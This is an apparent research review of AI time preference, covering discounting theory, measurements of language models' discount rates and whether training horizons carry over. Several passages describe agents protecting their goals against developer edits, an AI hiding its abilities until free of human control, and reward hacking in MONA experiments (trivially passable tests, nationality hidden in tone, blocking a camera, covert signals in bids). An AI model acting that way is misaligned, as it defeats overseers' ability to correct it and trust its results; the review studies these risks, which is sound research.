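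Training could still remove such a goal if it lowers the model's reward. Carlsmith considers whether there may be "slack", meaning that training may leave in place goals that earn slightly less than the maximum reward. If a long-term concern lowers a model's score by 0.1% on average, while scores vary by 10% between attempts for unrelated reasons, the algorithm would need a very large number of attempts to detect the difference. But developers can also look for such goals, for instance by creating situations in which a model gains reward only by sacrificing later outcomes, and Carlsmith counts this as a reason why goals that extend beyond the episode might not survive.

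It is also unclear what counts as lasting beyond the episode. A model may do in an hour what would take a person a week, and many copies may run at once. A goal that extends to tomorrow evening could therefore span thousands of the model's episodes but very little calendar time. Carlsmith says that differences between "model time" and "calendar time" complicate the question.

The argument is more convincing for goals that extend beyond the episode, such as keeping a forest alive. Goals such as winning the current game or satisfying the person in a conversation end when the game or conversation does, without any extra work by the developers. Much of what reinforcement learning rewards is short-term in this way. Text written by people also contains plenty of impatience, which a model could learn along with concern for the future.

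Some people make the stronger claim that an agent able to reason well about the distant future will almost certainly come to care about it, because nobody knows how to train that ability without also producing the concern. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which would include a brilliant agent that cares only about the next hour. But the thesis doesn't tell us how often training would produce such an agent. *The Superintelligent Will* says explicitly that a combination can be possible without being easy to produce.

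### Binding the later self

An agent that discounts hyperbolically has a reason to interfere with its own later choices. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) applies this to advanced AI. Its example agent values a payment t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its size. On Monday, the agent learns that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 8 to the agent and the 30 is worth 10, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 15, so it takes the 16.

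The Monday agent would give up as much as 2 units to prevent this. In 1955, Robert Strotz described how people who foresee their own change of mind can commit themselves in advance, or at least choose plans they will actually follow. An AI might have more drastic methods. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could make its later self less intelligent or withhold information from it, so that the later self would find it safer to follow instructions.

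The agent could also rewrite its preferences. Under the new rule, a payment due in t days is worth 1/(1 + t + m) of its face value, where m is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10. The agent now waits, as the Monday agent wanted. The discount factor for a one-day delay is (1 + m)/(2 + m), which starts at 0.5 on the day of the rewrite and reaches 0.91 after nine days and 0.99 after 98. The agent becomes more patient over time, much like Hutter's agents whose horizons grow with age.

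This happens only because the original agent was already patient about choices between distant dates. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 a day never reverses its choice, so it gains nothing from a rewrite. It prefers the 16 on both days, although on Monday it discounts the next day exactly as much as the hyperbolic agent does.

Consistency can even shorten an agent's horizon. Suppose that each day an agent values rewards over the next ten days equally and ignores any after that. On day 1, it cares about days 1 to 10, and it wants its later self to care about the same days. But on day 6 it will care about days 6 to 15, and may sacrifice something on day 10 for a larger gain on day 12. If the agent rewrites itself on day 1 to keep its day 1 preferences, then on day 6 it will care only about days 6 to 10, and from day 11 it will care about nothing.

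An agent also has no reason to rewrite itself when its changes of mind come from poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson's agent sometimes reverses its choices as events approach because its forecasts have improved. It prefers to leave the decision until it is better informed, so it has no reason to commit in advance.

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why even an agent with truly conflicting preferences might not change them. Its developers may have blocked such changes, or the agent may dislike changing itself. It may find it easier to bind its later self in another way. It may wait until it is free of human control, to avoid revealing what it can do, or delay the change because doing something else immediately is worth more. Finally, an agent that expects to travel close to the speed of light may lack a fixed clock by which to measure m.

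An agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate makes choices about money that look like exponential discounting, even if its underlying preferences are inconsistent over time. Consistent choices between sums of money are therefore weak evidence that an agent has corrected such an inconsistency or never had one.

### Competition between patient and impatient agents

Even if no agent becomes more patient, patient agents may come to own most of the resources. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if people discount at different fixed rates, the most patient will eventually hold all the capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that can't borrow against future income.

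Patient agents grow richer than impatient ones because they spend a smaller share of their wealth. Suppose two agents each have 100 units and earn 5% a year. One has a discount factor of 0.98 and spends 2% of its wealth at the start of each year. The other has a factor of 0.95 and spends 5%. (These rates are optimal if each doubling of spending is worth the same to the agent.) The first agent's wealth grows by 2.9% a year, and the second's shrinks by 0.25%. The patient agent owns 58% of the total after ten years and 96% after a century, when the two have about 1,744 and 78 units.

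This assumes that both agents are equally good at predicting the world. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), studied markets in which traders can bet on anything, and found that survival depends on accurate beliefs as well as patience. Suppose our two agents also bet against each other each year on a fair coin, and the patient one always thinks that heads has a 65% chance. The patient agent loses more from these bets than it gains from being patient, and the impatient agent ends up with nearly everything. A highly capable but impatient AI could likewise win against patient rivals with less accurate beliefs.

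In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson argues that selection acts on much more than savings. He expects competition between organisms, cultures and organisations to keep favouring those that can plan further ahead, until they dominate. He gives the examples of animals, which plan over parts of a chase, and farmers, who learned to save grain for winter and seed for spring. He thinks it would be good for dominant actors to take a long view, and suggests letting investment organisations reinvest everything they earn, so that those best at growing their assets take over.

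Hanson also supplies the best evidence that competition hasn't yet selected for long views. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* points out that rates of return on investments have long been well above rates of economic growth. An organisation that cared about the distant future could use such returns to buy influence over it cheaply, and many would have done so if competition had already favoured long views. Hanson considers three explanations and leans towards the last: that genes still set human time preferences, that people reason badly about the long term, and that cultures haven't yet found reliable ways to make long plans.

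Selection can also favour discounting. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, assumes that evolution has already settled human time preferences and derives a long-term real interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. Roughly, a child carries half a parent's genes, so a benefit to the child a generation later counts for half as much. Software that makes exact copies of itself wouldn't have this reason to discount.

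Developers currently choose which AI systems to copy and improve largely by their test results and sales, so a model's patience affects whether it is chosen only if it affects those results. The argument about savers would apply more directly to AI agents that held assets, reinvested their profits and kept their preferences for decades.

### Why an impatient agent would stay impatient

The most serious problem for this view is an agent that discounts steeply but consistently. Suppose an agent discounts at 50% a year and has 100 units, which it can spend now or invest at 10% a year. It would spend them now, but its developers offer an edit that would lower its discount rate to 1%. The edited agent would invest the units for ten years and then spend 259. The current agent has to decide whether to accept the edit, and it values 259 units in ten years at only 4.5 units today, so by its own standards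 the edit would destroy over 95% of the value of what it has.

A more intelligent agent would calculate this loss more accurately and still refuse. The same reasoning that leads capable agents to gather resources also leads them to protect their goals, and an agent's discount rate is part of its goals. Omohundro expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions (the rules by which they rank outcomes) from modification. Gallow reached a similar conclusion about agents with random desires. If they are right, an agent that discounts the future steeply becomes better able to preserve its discount rate as it becomes more capable.

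Miller and Yampolskiy discuss one exception, also recognised by Omohundro, in which an agent changes its preferences to influence how others treat it. For example, an agent that visibly hates giving in to blackmail is a less attractive target. Similarly, our steep discounter would accept the edit if someone immediately paid it more than 95.5 units. Potential partners might pay for this if they wanted someone they could trust with a long project.

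Its impatience also limits how hard it will resist changes to its preferences. It values outcomes ten or more years away at less than 2% of immediate ones, so it would give up very little today to prevent a change that takes effect in ten years. Developers who planned far enough ahead might therefore meet little resistance.

The objection applies to agents that already have a steep and consistent discount rate, but it gives no reason to think that training produces such agents. If Carlsmith is right that learned goals usually lack a time limit, most agents would begin with little pure time preference, and goal protection would preserve their patience just as firmly.

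### Acting patiently and valuing the future

An agent acts patiently when it gives up something now for more later. It values the future when later outcomes matter to it nearly as much as immediate ones. Applying each of the five arguments to an agent with a steady discount rate of 50% a year shows that they have different implications for acting patiently and for valuing the future.

| Argument | What it is about | Effect on an agent with a steady 50% rate |
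|---|---|---|
| Resources | Behaviour | It waits as long as returns exceed 50% a year |
| Foresight | Behaviour | It trusts its forecasts more but still discounts at 50% |
| Goals without a time limit | Preferences formed in training | None, because it already has a steep discount rate |
| Consistency | Preferences that conflict over time | None, because its preferences don't conflict |
| Selection | Populations | It stays impatient and loses ground to patient agents with equally good beliefs |

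The arguments from resources and foresight still hold despite the objection, because neither requires an agent to change what it wants. Together they make it likely that capable agents will often wait, at least when returns are high and forecasts are reliable. The argument from goals without a time limit also holds, but it depends on uncertain facts about training and would apply to models regardless of how capable they are. Consistency makes agents more patient only if they discount in particular ways, and selection requires conditions that today's AI systems mostly don't meet. None of these five arguments shows that an agent comes to value the future more as it becomes more capable.

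The difference shows when circumstances change. In the theorem example, the agents with discount rates of 50% and 1% both invest everything for the first three years, and someone who watched them during that time could conclude that both were patient. In the fourth year, growth falls to 40%, and the impatient agent spends its whole budget.

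## The view that language models have no settled time preference of their own

The views covered so far are about where an agent's patience comes from. A third view is that language models may not have a settled time preference to explain. Suppose someone asks a model whether it would take $100 now or $120 in a year, and it picks the $120. There are four arguments that this choice tells us little about what the model values, even though it seems to show that the model discounts the future at less than 20% a year. The arguments concern the use of money, the model's role as an adviser, its training on human text, and the fact that it doesn't live through the delay.

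### Money can be lent and borrowed

Economists have long asked people such questions, and some now doubt that the answers measure time preference. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Time Preferences* that the questions directly measure a required rate of return, the extra return that would make someone just willing to wait. This equals the person's discount rate only under strong assumptions, because people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it.

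Suppose everyone can borrow and lend at 5% a year, and two people are each offered $100 now or $120 in a year. One discounts at 1% a year and the other at 50%. Both should take the $120, because even the impatient one can borrow about $114 against it and spend that today. If the later payment were only $104, both should take the $100, because even the patient one could lend it and have $105 in a year. Both switch to the later payment at $105, so their choices imply a rate of 5% for both. Cohen and colleagues conclude that in such a market the choices reveal "little or nothing" about discount rates.

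Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams argued in 1999 that such people's choices reveal their patience only if the rate of return they require for waiting lies between the two interest rates. For someone who earns 3% on savings and pays 20% on loans, a required return of 12% would reflect their own patience rather than the bank's interest rates.

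Robin Cubitt and Daniel Read showed in 2007 that even this is too optimistic. Suppose a woman doesn't discount the future, has no other money, can save without interest but can't borrow, and values each year's spending at the square root of the amount. Spending $20 next year is worth 4.47 to her and spending $15 today is worth 3.87, so she would rather spend the $20. But if she must choose between receiving $15 today and $20 next year, she looks impatient and takes the $15, because spending half of it today and half next year is worth 5.48.

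This criticism assumes that people take outside interest rates into account. Nearly 90% of the papers in Cohen and colleagues' survey assumed instead that people spend each payment when it arrives. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* (Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues, 2018) also raises the possibility that people consider each choice in isolation and don't think of market rates.

We face the same uncertainty when a language model answers "$120". It might have calculated a present value at 5%, or it might have treated the question as one about willingness to wait. *LLM economicus?* (2024), a study of models' economic choices, accepts that there is no agreed rational discount rate for money, because the right rate depends on factors such as interest rates.

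### Advice to someone else

Many prompts ask the model to choose for another person. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) begins its prompt with "You're making a choice for a user" and then offers $100 now or another sum later. The right choice depends on the user's finances. If the later sum is $120 in a year, a user with credit card debt at 22% should take the $100, because paying off that much debt today avoids owing $122 by then. A user with no debts and a savings account at 4% should wait for the $120. The prompt doesn't mention debts or savings, so the model has to assume something about a typical user.

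In another version, Fish and colleagues state the continuously compounded interest rate that the user wants the model to apply. At 18%, $100 grows to $119.72 in a year, so the model should choose $120 later. At 19%, it grows to $120.92, so the model should choose $100 now. A competent model can give either answer on request without any change in its own preferences, if it has any. When nobody states a rate, the answer shows which rate the model uses by default on a user's behalf, which is weak evidence of how the model itself values time.

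Researchers can try to separate a model's advice from its own choice by varying its role. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) does this with a question about tact, in which someone has baked a cake and the speaker must decide what to say about it. In one version the speaker is a third person, in another a user asks what to say, and in another the model is the speaker. For choices about money, a researcher could ask what a third person will choose, what the user should choose and what the model chooses. If the last two answers differed, the advice would be a poor guide to the model's own choice.

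A model's answer to a single question is limited evidence even of the advice it would give. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) warns that attitudes elicited from a model in isolation may not carry over to its advice in natural conversations, where users can explain their situation and disagree.

### Reproducing what people say

Language models learn from text that includes people's remarks about saving and spending, reports of experiments in which people were impatient, and textbooks that explain how to calculate a present value. A model would answer the same question differently depending on which of these it imitated. Some researchers want models to imitate people. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, explored whether GPT models could emulate human survey respondents. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce human discount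 rates whether or not it had any time preference of its own.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, warn that a model may act "more like an economics student than a simulated agent" if it recognises a standard question. They also note that developers train models to give answers people like, so a model may pass up a better payoff to seem fair or agreeable. A model might likewise choose to wait for a larger sum because waiting sounds prudent.

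*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model explained its own answers as imitation. The study gave models eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth, and the model had to name the first question in which it would choose the later payment.

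A DeepSeek model named question 7, where the earlier payment was 14 cents, and at first said the extra 6 cents justified the wait. When the researchers asked how it knew this, it replied that it had no personal preferences, no inherent sense of time and no use for money. It said it had recognised a classic experiment, drawn on research into human impatience by David Laibson (one of Cohen's co-authors), and simulated a likely human response. It had named question 5 on another occasion, and it explained that both answers were plausible for a person.

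The market-rate argument can't account for these answers. Someone who followed interest rates would wait from question 2 onwards, because getting 20 cents instead of 19 is a return of over 5% in three weeks. Imitation fits better, but the model's explanation is weak evidence of how it produced its answers. It gave this explanation only after a more ordinary one, and it described the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, when it is 43%. Models also learn how people expect an AI to describe itself, so its statement that it had no preferences may be imitation too. The exchange shows that the model could connect the question with the research literature, which makes imitation a serious possibility.

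### Nothing for the delay to cost

The usual reasons for wanting money sooner apply to someone who will receive it. A chatbot asked whether it would prefer $100 now or in a year won't receive the money either way, and it won't spend the year waiting for it.

Economists value a payment of x dollars after a delay t at D(t) × u(x), where u(x) is the value of having the money and D(t) is the weight left after the delay. If money is no use to the model, u(x) is always 0, so every payment has a value of 0 whatever D(t) is. The model still chooses between payments because it was prompted to, but its time preference can't have decided the choice.

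Economists who distrust money tasks sometimes use rewards that people consume immediately, such as squirts of juice for thirsty volunteers, or work that people have to do on a particular date. An equivalent for a language model is harder to find, but a model could have a goal for which timing matters, such as repairing a fault before it spreads. An agent with a budget also has a use for money, and $120 in a year won't help if its project is due in six months. The argument therefore applies much more to chatbots answering hypothetical questions than to agents that control resources. Even for a chatbot, it shows only that questions about money can't reveal a time preference, and the model might still have one about other things.

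### Why a steady pattern might be enough

Defenders of these measurements can reply that a consistent pattern of choices matters wherever it came from. People learn much of their attitude to saving from their parents and society, and we still regard it as their own.

Revealed-preference theory, which the economists Paul Samuelson and Sydney Afriat developed, is a similar method of inferring an agent's preferences from its choices, as long as those choices are consistent. A model that chooses $100 now over $115 in a year, but $112 in a year over $100 now, is inconsistent, because $115 is better than $112. If the model instead rejects every later sum below some cut-off and accepts every sum above it, a single rate describes all its choices. The theory doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Cook and colleagues apply it to language models while stating that these models "don't actually want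 anything".

Fish and colleagues also study models as economic agents "in their own right", and they set two conditions for treating a model's measured rate as meaningful. The first is reliability, meaning the model's choices must be close to those of someone who applies one fixed rate. They ask each question 20 times and swap the order of the options in half the repetitions, so a model that always picks the first option scores badly. The second is competency, meaning the model must be able to apply a stated interest rate correctly, since otherwise its choices might reflect poor arithmetic.

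A default discount rate can have large effects once a model acts for many people. Suppose it has to choose for each user between $10,000 today and $15,000 in seven years. At 5% a year, the later payment is worth about $10,700 today, so the model waits. At 7%, it is worth about $9,300, so the model takes the money now. The users get the same result whether the model's rate comes from a textbook or from a preference of its own.

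Where a model's discount rate comes from matters more when circumstances change. Suppose the market interest rate is 5%, and two models both switch from taking $100 now to waiting a year when the later payment reaches $105. One looks up the market rate, and the other always uses 5%. If the market rate rises to 8%, the first model will switch at $108 and the second will still switch at $105. Their earlier choices were identical and equally consistent, so we couldn't have predicted this difference from them.

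Some philosophers would also want more evidence than consistent choices. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Answering a questionnaire consistently is a narrow disposition, since a model could do so and still never give up an immediate gain for a later one while working on a task.

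### Predictions about wording, role and stakes

Sceptics expect a model's discount rate to change with the wording, even when the options stay the same. If the same offer appears in an economics exercise, a casual chat and a set of company accounts, a model that imitates each kind of text could show three different rates. Those who think models have a settled time preference expect roughly the same rate in each. Both sides can accept that adding an interest rate or a risk of non-payment to the prompt will change the model's answer, because it changes the offer. Both can also accept that changing the user's name will make little difference, so steadiness under such small changes doesn't favour either side.

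Researchers disagree about how to word a fair test. Cook and colleagues describe disguising standard experiments as unfamiliar scenarios so that models don't recall the published results. They contrast this with a proposal by Gui and Toubia to tell the model openly what the experiment varies. Otherwise the model may read too much into a detail, for example by suspecting fraud if someone offers $250 in a year instead of $100 now.

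The two sides also disagree about roles. Mazyaki and colleagues prompt models to answer as a human, an AI agent or a finance minister, among other roles. Sceptics expect a model's discount rate to change with the role, and they count "helpful assistant" as one more role, which the model plays when the prompt doesn't assign another. Defenders can accept that a model plays roles on request, but they expect it to return to the same rate when the instruction is removed, and to use that rate for its own choices as well as for advice.

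Sceptics expect a model's answers to hypothetical questions to predict its behaviour poorly when the stakes are real, while those who think it has a settled time preference expect its choices to show the same discount rate. A researcher could test this by offering an agent 100 hours of computing time today or 120 hours next week, for a job due in ten days, and comparing its choice with its answer to a similar hypothetical question.

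Raising the sums in a hypothetical question is less informative, because a model that imitates people and a model that has acquired a humanlike time preference from its training should respond in the same way. People usually discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so both models should wait more readily when the choice is between $100,000 and $120,000.

A model could also pass all these tests by always applying a market rate of 5%. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the interest rate as well, or ask about something that can't earn interest, such as whether a patient should recover sooner or more completely.

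## Whether the training discount carries over to the trained agent

If training determines how far ahead an agent looks, an agent trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0 should ignore everything after its next reward. Some researchers want such agents because they may be safer. Their experiments show that setting γ to 0 in the code doesn't always produce one. Other parts of the training process can reward a sacrifice now for a benefit later, and an agent can also learn to make the sacrifice by mistake.

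### A game against one's own past moves

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and the one before it.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
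|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. Always defecting therefore averages −1/2 per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. The team set γ to 0, so an agent that learned to maximize its objective would defect every time. Defection was the desired result because it meant that the agent was ignoring the future.

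With ordinary training, the agents almost always learned to defect. The team then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still updated itself with γ = 0, which pushed it towards defection. But the outer loop ranked learners by their latest reward, which was 0 for a learner that had been cooperating for a while and −1/2 for one that had been defecting, so it kept copying cooperators. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often cooperated more than they defected.

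This happened even when the outer loop replaced learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain why with an example of five cooperators. One of them starts to defect and gets 1/2 while the others get 0, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step the copy gets 1/2, but the original gets −1/2 because its own earlier defection now counts against it. A defector does well once and badly from then on, so defection doesn't take over.

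Q-learning agents sometimes cooperated without any outer loop. A Q-learning agent estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In this game, its estimates were simple averages, and it couldn't observe its previous move. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −1/2. Cooperating can then look about as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, and the habit persisted in much longer runs. The agents always learned to defect unless the team gave them a special start, which included an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting.

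The outer-loop result fits the view that training fixes an agent's horizon, as long as "training" includes the outer loop, which favoured learners whose earlier moves had turned out well. The Q-learning result is harder to reconcile with that view, because nothing in that training favoured patience. The agent looked patient because it persistently misjudged which action gave more reward.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the game after every step, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

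The remedy didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation. A program predicted which articles users would click, and its recommendations changed both users' interests and how often they came back. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Swapping the programs between groups of users made no clear difference to the drift. Krueger and colleagues consider the remedy unsuitable here because the groups become increasingly different, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for the next.

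### Retraining on a long-term measure

Developers can also make a system favour long-term results through the metric they choose. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, discuss recommender systems that predict a long-term result for each possible recommendation, such as the length of the user's whole session, and pick the recommendation with the highest prediction. YouTube used session watch time in this way in 2016. Such a system makes each choice separately and never adds up future rewards, but its developers keep retraining the predictor on sessions that the latest version produced. Carroll and colleagues argue that this repeated retraining moves the system's behaviour towards what full long-horizon reinforcement learning would produce.

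Suppose, for example, that a session has three slots. In each slot, the system offers either a popular clip, after which the viewer leaves, or the next part of a documentary. A clip brings 8 minutes of viewing in the first slot, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. The parts of the documentary last 1, 1 and 20 minutes. The first version of the system always offers clips, except in occasional experiments that supply data on the documentary. The table gives the predicted minutes of viewing from each slot to the end of the session.

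| Round of retraining | Slot 1: clip / documentary | Slot 2: clip / documentary | Slot 3: clip / documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 7 | 6 / 5 | 4 / 20 |
| 2 | 8 / 7 | 6 / 21 | 4 / 20 |
| 3 | 8 / 22 | 6 / 21 | 4 / 20 |

After the first round, the system switches to the documentary only in slot 3. This makes the documentary a better choice in slot 2, which the predictor learns in the second round. In the third round, it learns the same for slot 1. The system now chooses a 1-minute opening part over an 8-minute clip because a longer session follows. Each round carries the large reward back by one slot, much as Bellman updates do.

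The argument assumes that the predictions are accurate and that users' habits stay the same. Real systems also filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers have yet to study how much these factors matter in practice. The measure the system predicts also limits the system's horizon. In the example, the system gives no weight to whether the viewer comes back next week. If it predicted whether users would still subscribe in a year, repeated retraining could extend its horizon to a year, although it would still choose one recommendation at a time.

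### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately put forecasts into the reward in their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an approval score, which is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, and gives the score without seeing the action's later results. An agent can therefore learn a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer, but it gets no reward for later payoffs the overseer doesn't foresee. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one.

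The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same right answer. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code was worse and did badly on a separate set of good tests.

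In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass the nationality on through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the team changed only her nationality to English, it stressed her low disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its results.

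The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both boxes in to earn the reward twice. Agents with long horizons did this, while agents with a one-step horizon and accurate approval scores didn't. When the team added random errors to the scores, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizon still did it well without cheating.

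The first two settings are good evidence that limiting which rewards count changes what a language model learns. In the programming task, the models tried the cheating strategy under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it. But these episodes had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about horizons of hundreds of steps.

A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, had a less clear result. The team expected that ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole series would teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried such deals, and sometimes hid information in their opening bids. But they ended up bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA, so counting later rewards in training was not enough to make them act on those rewards. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem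 with the learning set-up.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. For example, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have given the move a low score. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, both because of this drawback and because those systems can do only limited harm. They also prove that the drawback shrinks as the approval scores improve. If the scores equal the future reward an expert would expect from each situation, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If they equal the future reward under the best possible behaviour, the agent does as well as one with an unlimited horizon, even though it was trained with γ = 0.

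The source of the approval scores also matters. In one version of the loan task, the team let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the result to score the rewritten text. The model again learned to encode nationality, because the score for the first step now depended on the later reward.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the discount factor

An agent that always cooperates in Krueger and colleagues' game may have a discount factor of 0.8. It then gives up 0.5 now for a later benefit worth 0.8 to it, a net gain of 0.3. Or it may have a discount factor of 0 and value cooperating for its own sake at 0.8, which also gives a net gain of 0.3. We couldn't tell these two agents apart from their moves in this game. MONA's approval score plays the same role as the value the second agent places on cooperating.

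We could learn more by giving the benefit of the agents' next move to someone else and letting them know. The patient agent would then defect and the other would keep cooperating, but an agent that had merely learned a habit would keep cooperating too. If an agent changed its behaviour, that would show that it gives some weight to later rewards, but a lack of change could mean that it is either impatient or simply inflexible.

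Even when we know exactly what an agent values, its choices may narrow its discount factor only to a wide range. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a planning agent that could collect either 4 points at every step or 1,000 points every six steps. The agent always took the 4 points when its discount factor was 0.4 or lower, always waited for the 1,000 when it was 0.6 or higher, and switched between the two at 0.5. Someone who saw this agent wait couldn't tell whether its factor was 0.6 or 0.9.

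As in Samiei and colleagues' choice between two branches, the same behaviour can also be best at both short and long horizons. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can leave a user alone and earn 1 point per step, or try to change the user's preferences. Trying loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, 8 points and so on, falling by 1 each step. Leaving the user alone scores higher over 2 to 5 steps, trying to change the user's preferences scores higher over 6 to 15 steps, and leaving the user alone scores higher again from 16 steps on.

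We may not know the shape of the discount curve either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent that can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise one step later for −16, and receive 30 one step after that. The agent discounts hyperbolically, valuing a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its size. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and the agent would rather go home. It could deal with this conflict in three ways.

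| How the agent deals with the conflict | What it does | Exponential discount factors that give the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks to its original plan | Buys the membership and exercises | Above about 0.59 |
| Doesn't notice the conflict | Buys the membership and goes home | None |
| Foresees its change of mind | Goes home immediately | Below about 0.59 |

All three agents have the same rewards and discount curve, but the first looks like a fairly patient exponential discounter and the last like an impatient one. Only the second, which wastes its money, is clearly not discounting exponentially.

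Skalse and Abate also study the reverse problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They prove that many reward functions would still fit even if an observer knew the agent's discount function and had unlimited data on its behaviour. Some of these reward functions lead to different behaviour under another discount function, so the observer can't predict what the agent would do if it had the same rewards but a different discount function, such as a more patient one. This holds in nearly every environment in which episodes end, provided that the two discount functions give the next step a different weight.

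### Haste and delay without a discount

Agents can also learn to hurry from their rewards alone. The grid environment in the MONA experiments gives the agent a penalty of 0.01 per step to encourage it to finish quickly. With this penalty, even an agent with γ = 1 won't take more than 100 extra steps to earn an extra reward of 1.

We can distinguish a per-step penalty from a discount by changing the size of the rewards. Suppose an agent loses 0.01 per step and can finish now for a reward of 1 or in 30 steps for 1.2. Waiting adds 0.2 in reward but 0.3 in penalties, so the agent finishes now. If we multiply both rewards by ten, waiting adds 2 in reward and still only 0.3 in penalties, so the agent waits. An agent that discounted exponentially and had no penalty would make the same choice both times, because the ratio between the rewards hasn't changed.

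A limited context window could have a similar effect on language models. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and an agent on a long task gradually fills it. Suppose training gives no reward to an attempt that runs out of room, and a model has an answer that is 80% likely to be right. Checking the answer would raise this to 90%, so the model should check if it has plenty of room. But if the check has a 15% chance of using up the remaining room, checking leads to success only 76.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.9), and the model should answer immediately. Training with γ = 1 could therefore teach a model to cut its work short as the window fills.

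This kind of haste would depend on how much room is left in the context window, while a constant discount applies equally at every point in the task. A model might also keep rushing out of habit when it no longer needed to, for example after developers enlarged the window. To test for this, researchers could give a model the same task with the same amount of text already in the window, and vary only how much room remained. If the model still rushed when it had plenty of room, it would probably be doing so out of habit.

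An agent can also delay for longer than its designers expect. Carroll and colleagues point out that a horizon can be either a deadline or a window that moves forward with the agent. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it stays where it is, and can leave at any step for a single reward of 2 points, after which it earns nothing. In a ten-step episode, it does best to stay for nine steps and leave on the tenth. If it runs without a deadline and plans ten steps ahead each time, it always plans to leave on the last of those steps. That step moves one step later each time it plans, so the agent never leaves. A developer who had watched it leave on time in every training episode might not expect this.

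### When the training horizon carries over

A trained agent is most likely to keep its training horizon when none of the rewards that shape it depend on anything beyond that horizon. This condition also applies to any forecasts in the rewards and to the results developers use to choose between versions of the agent.

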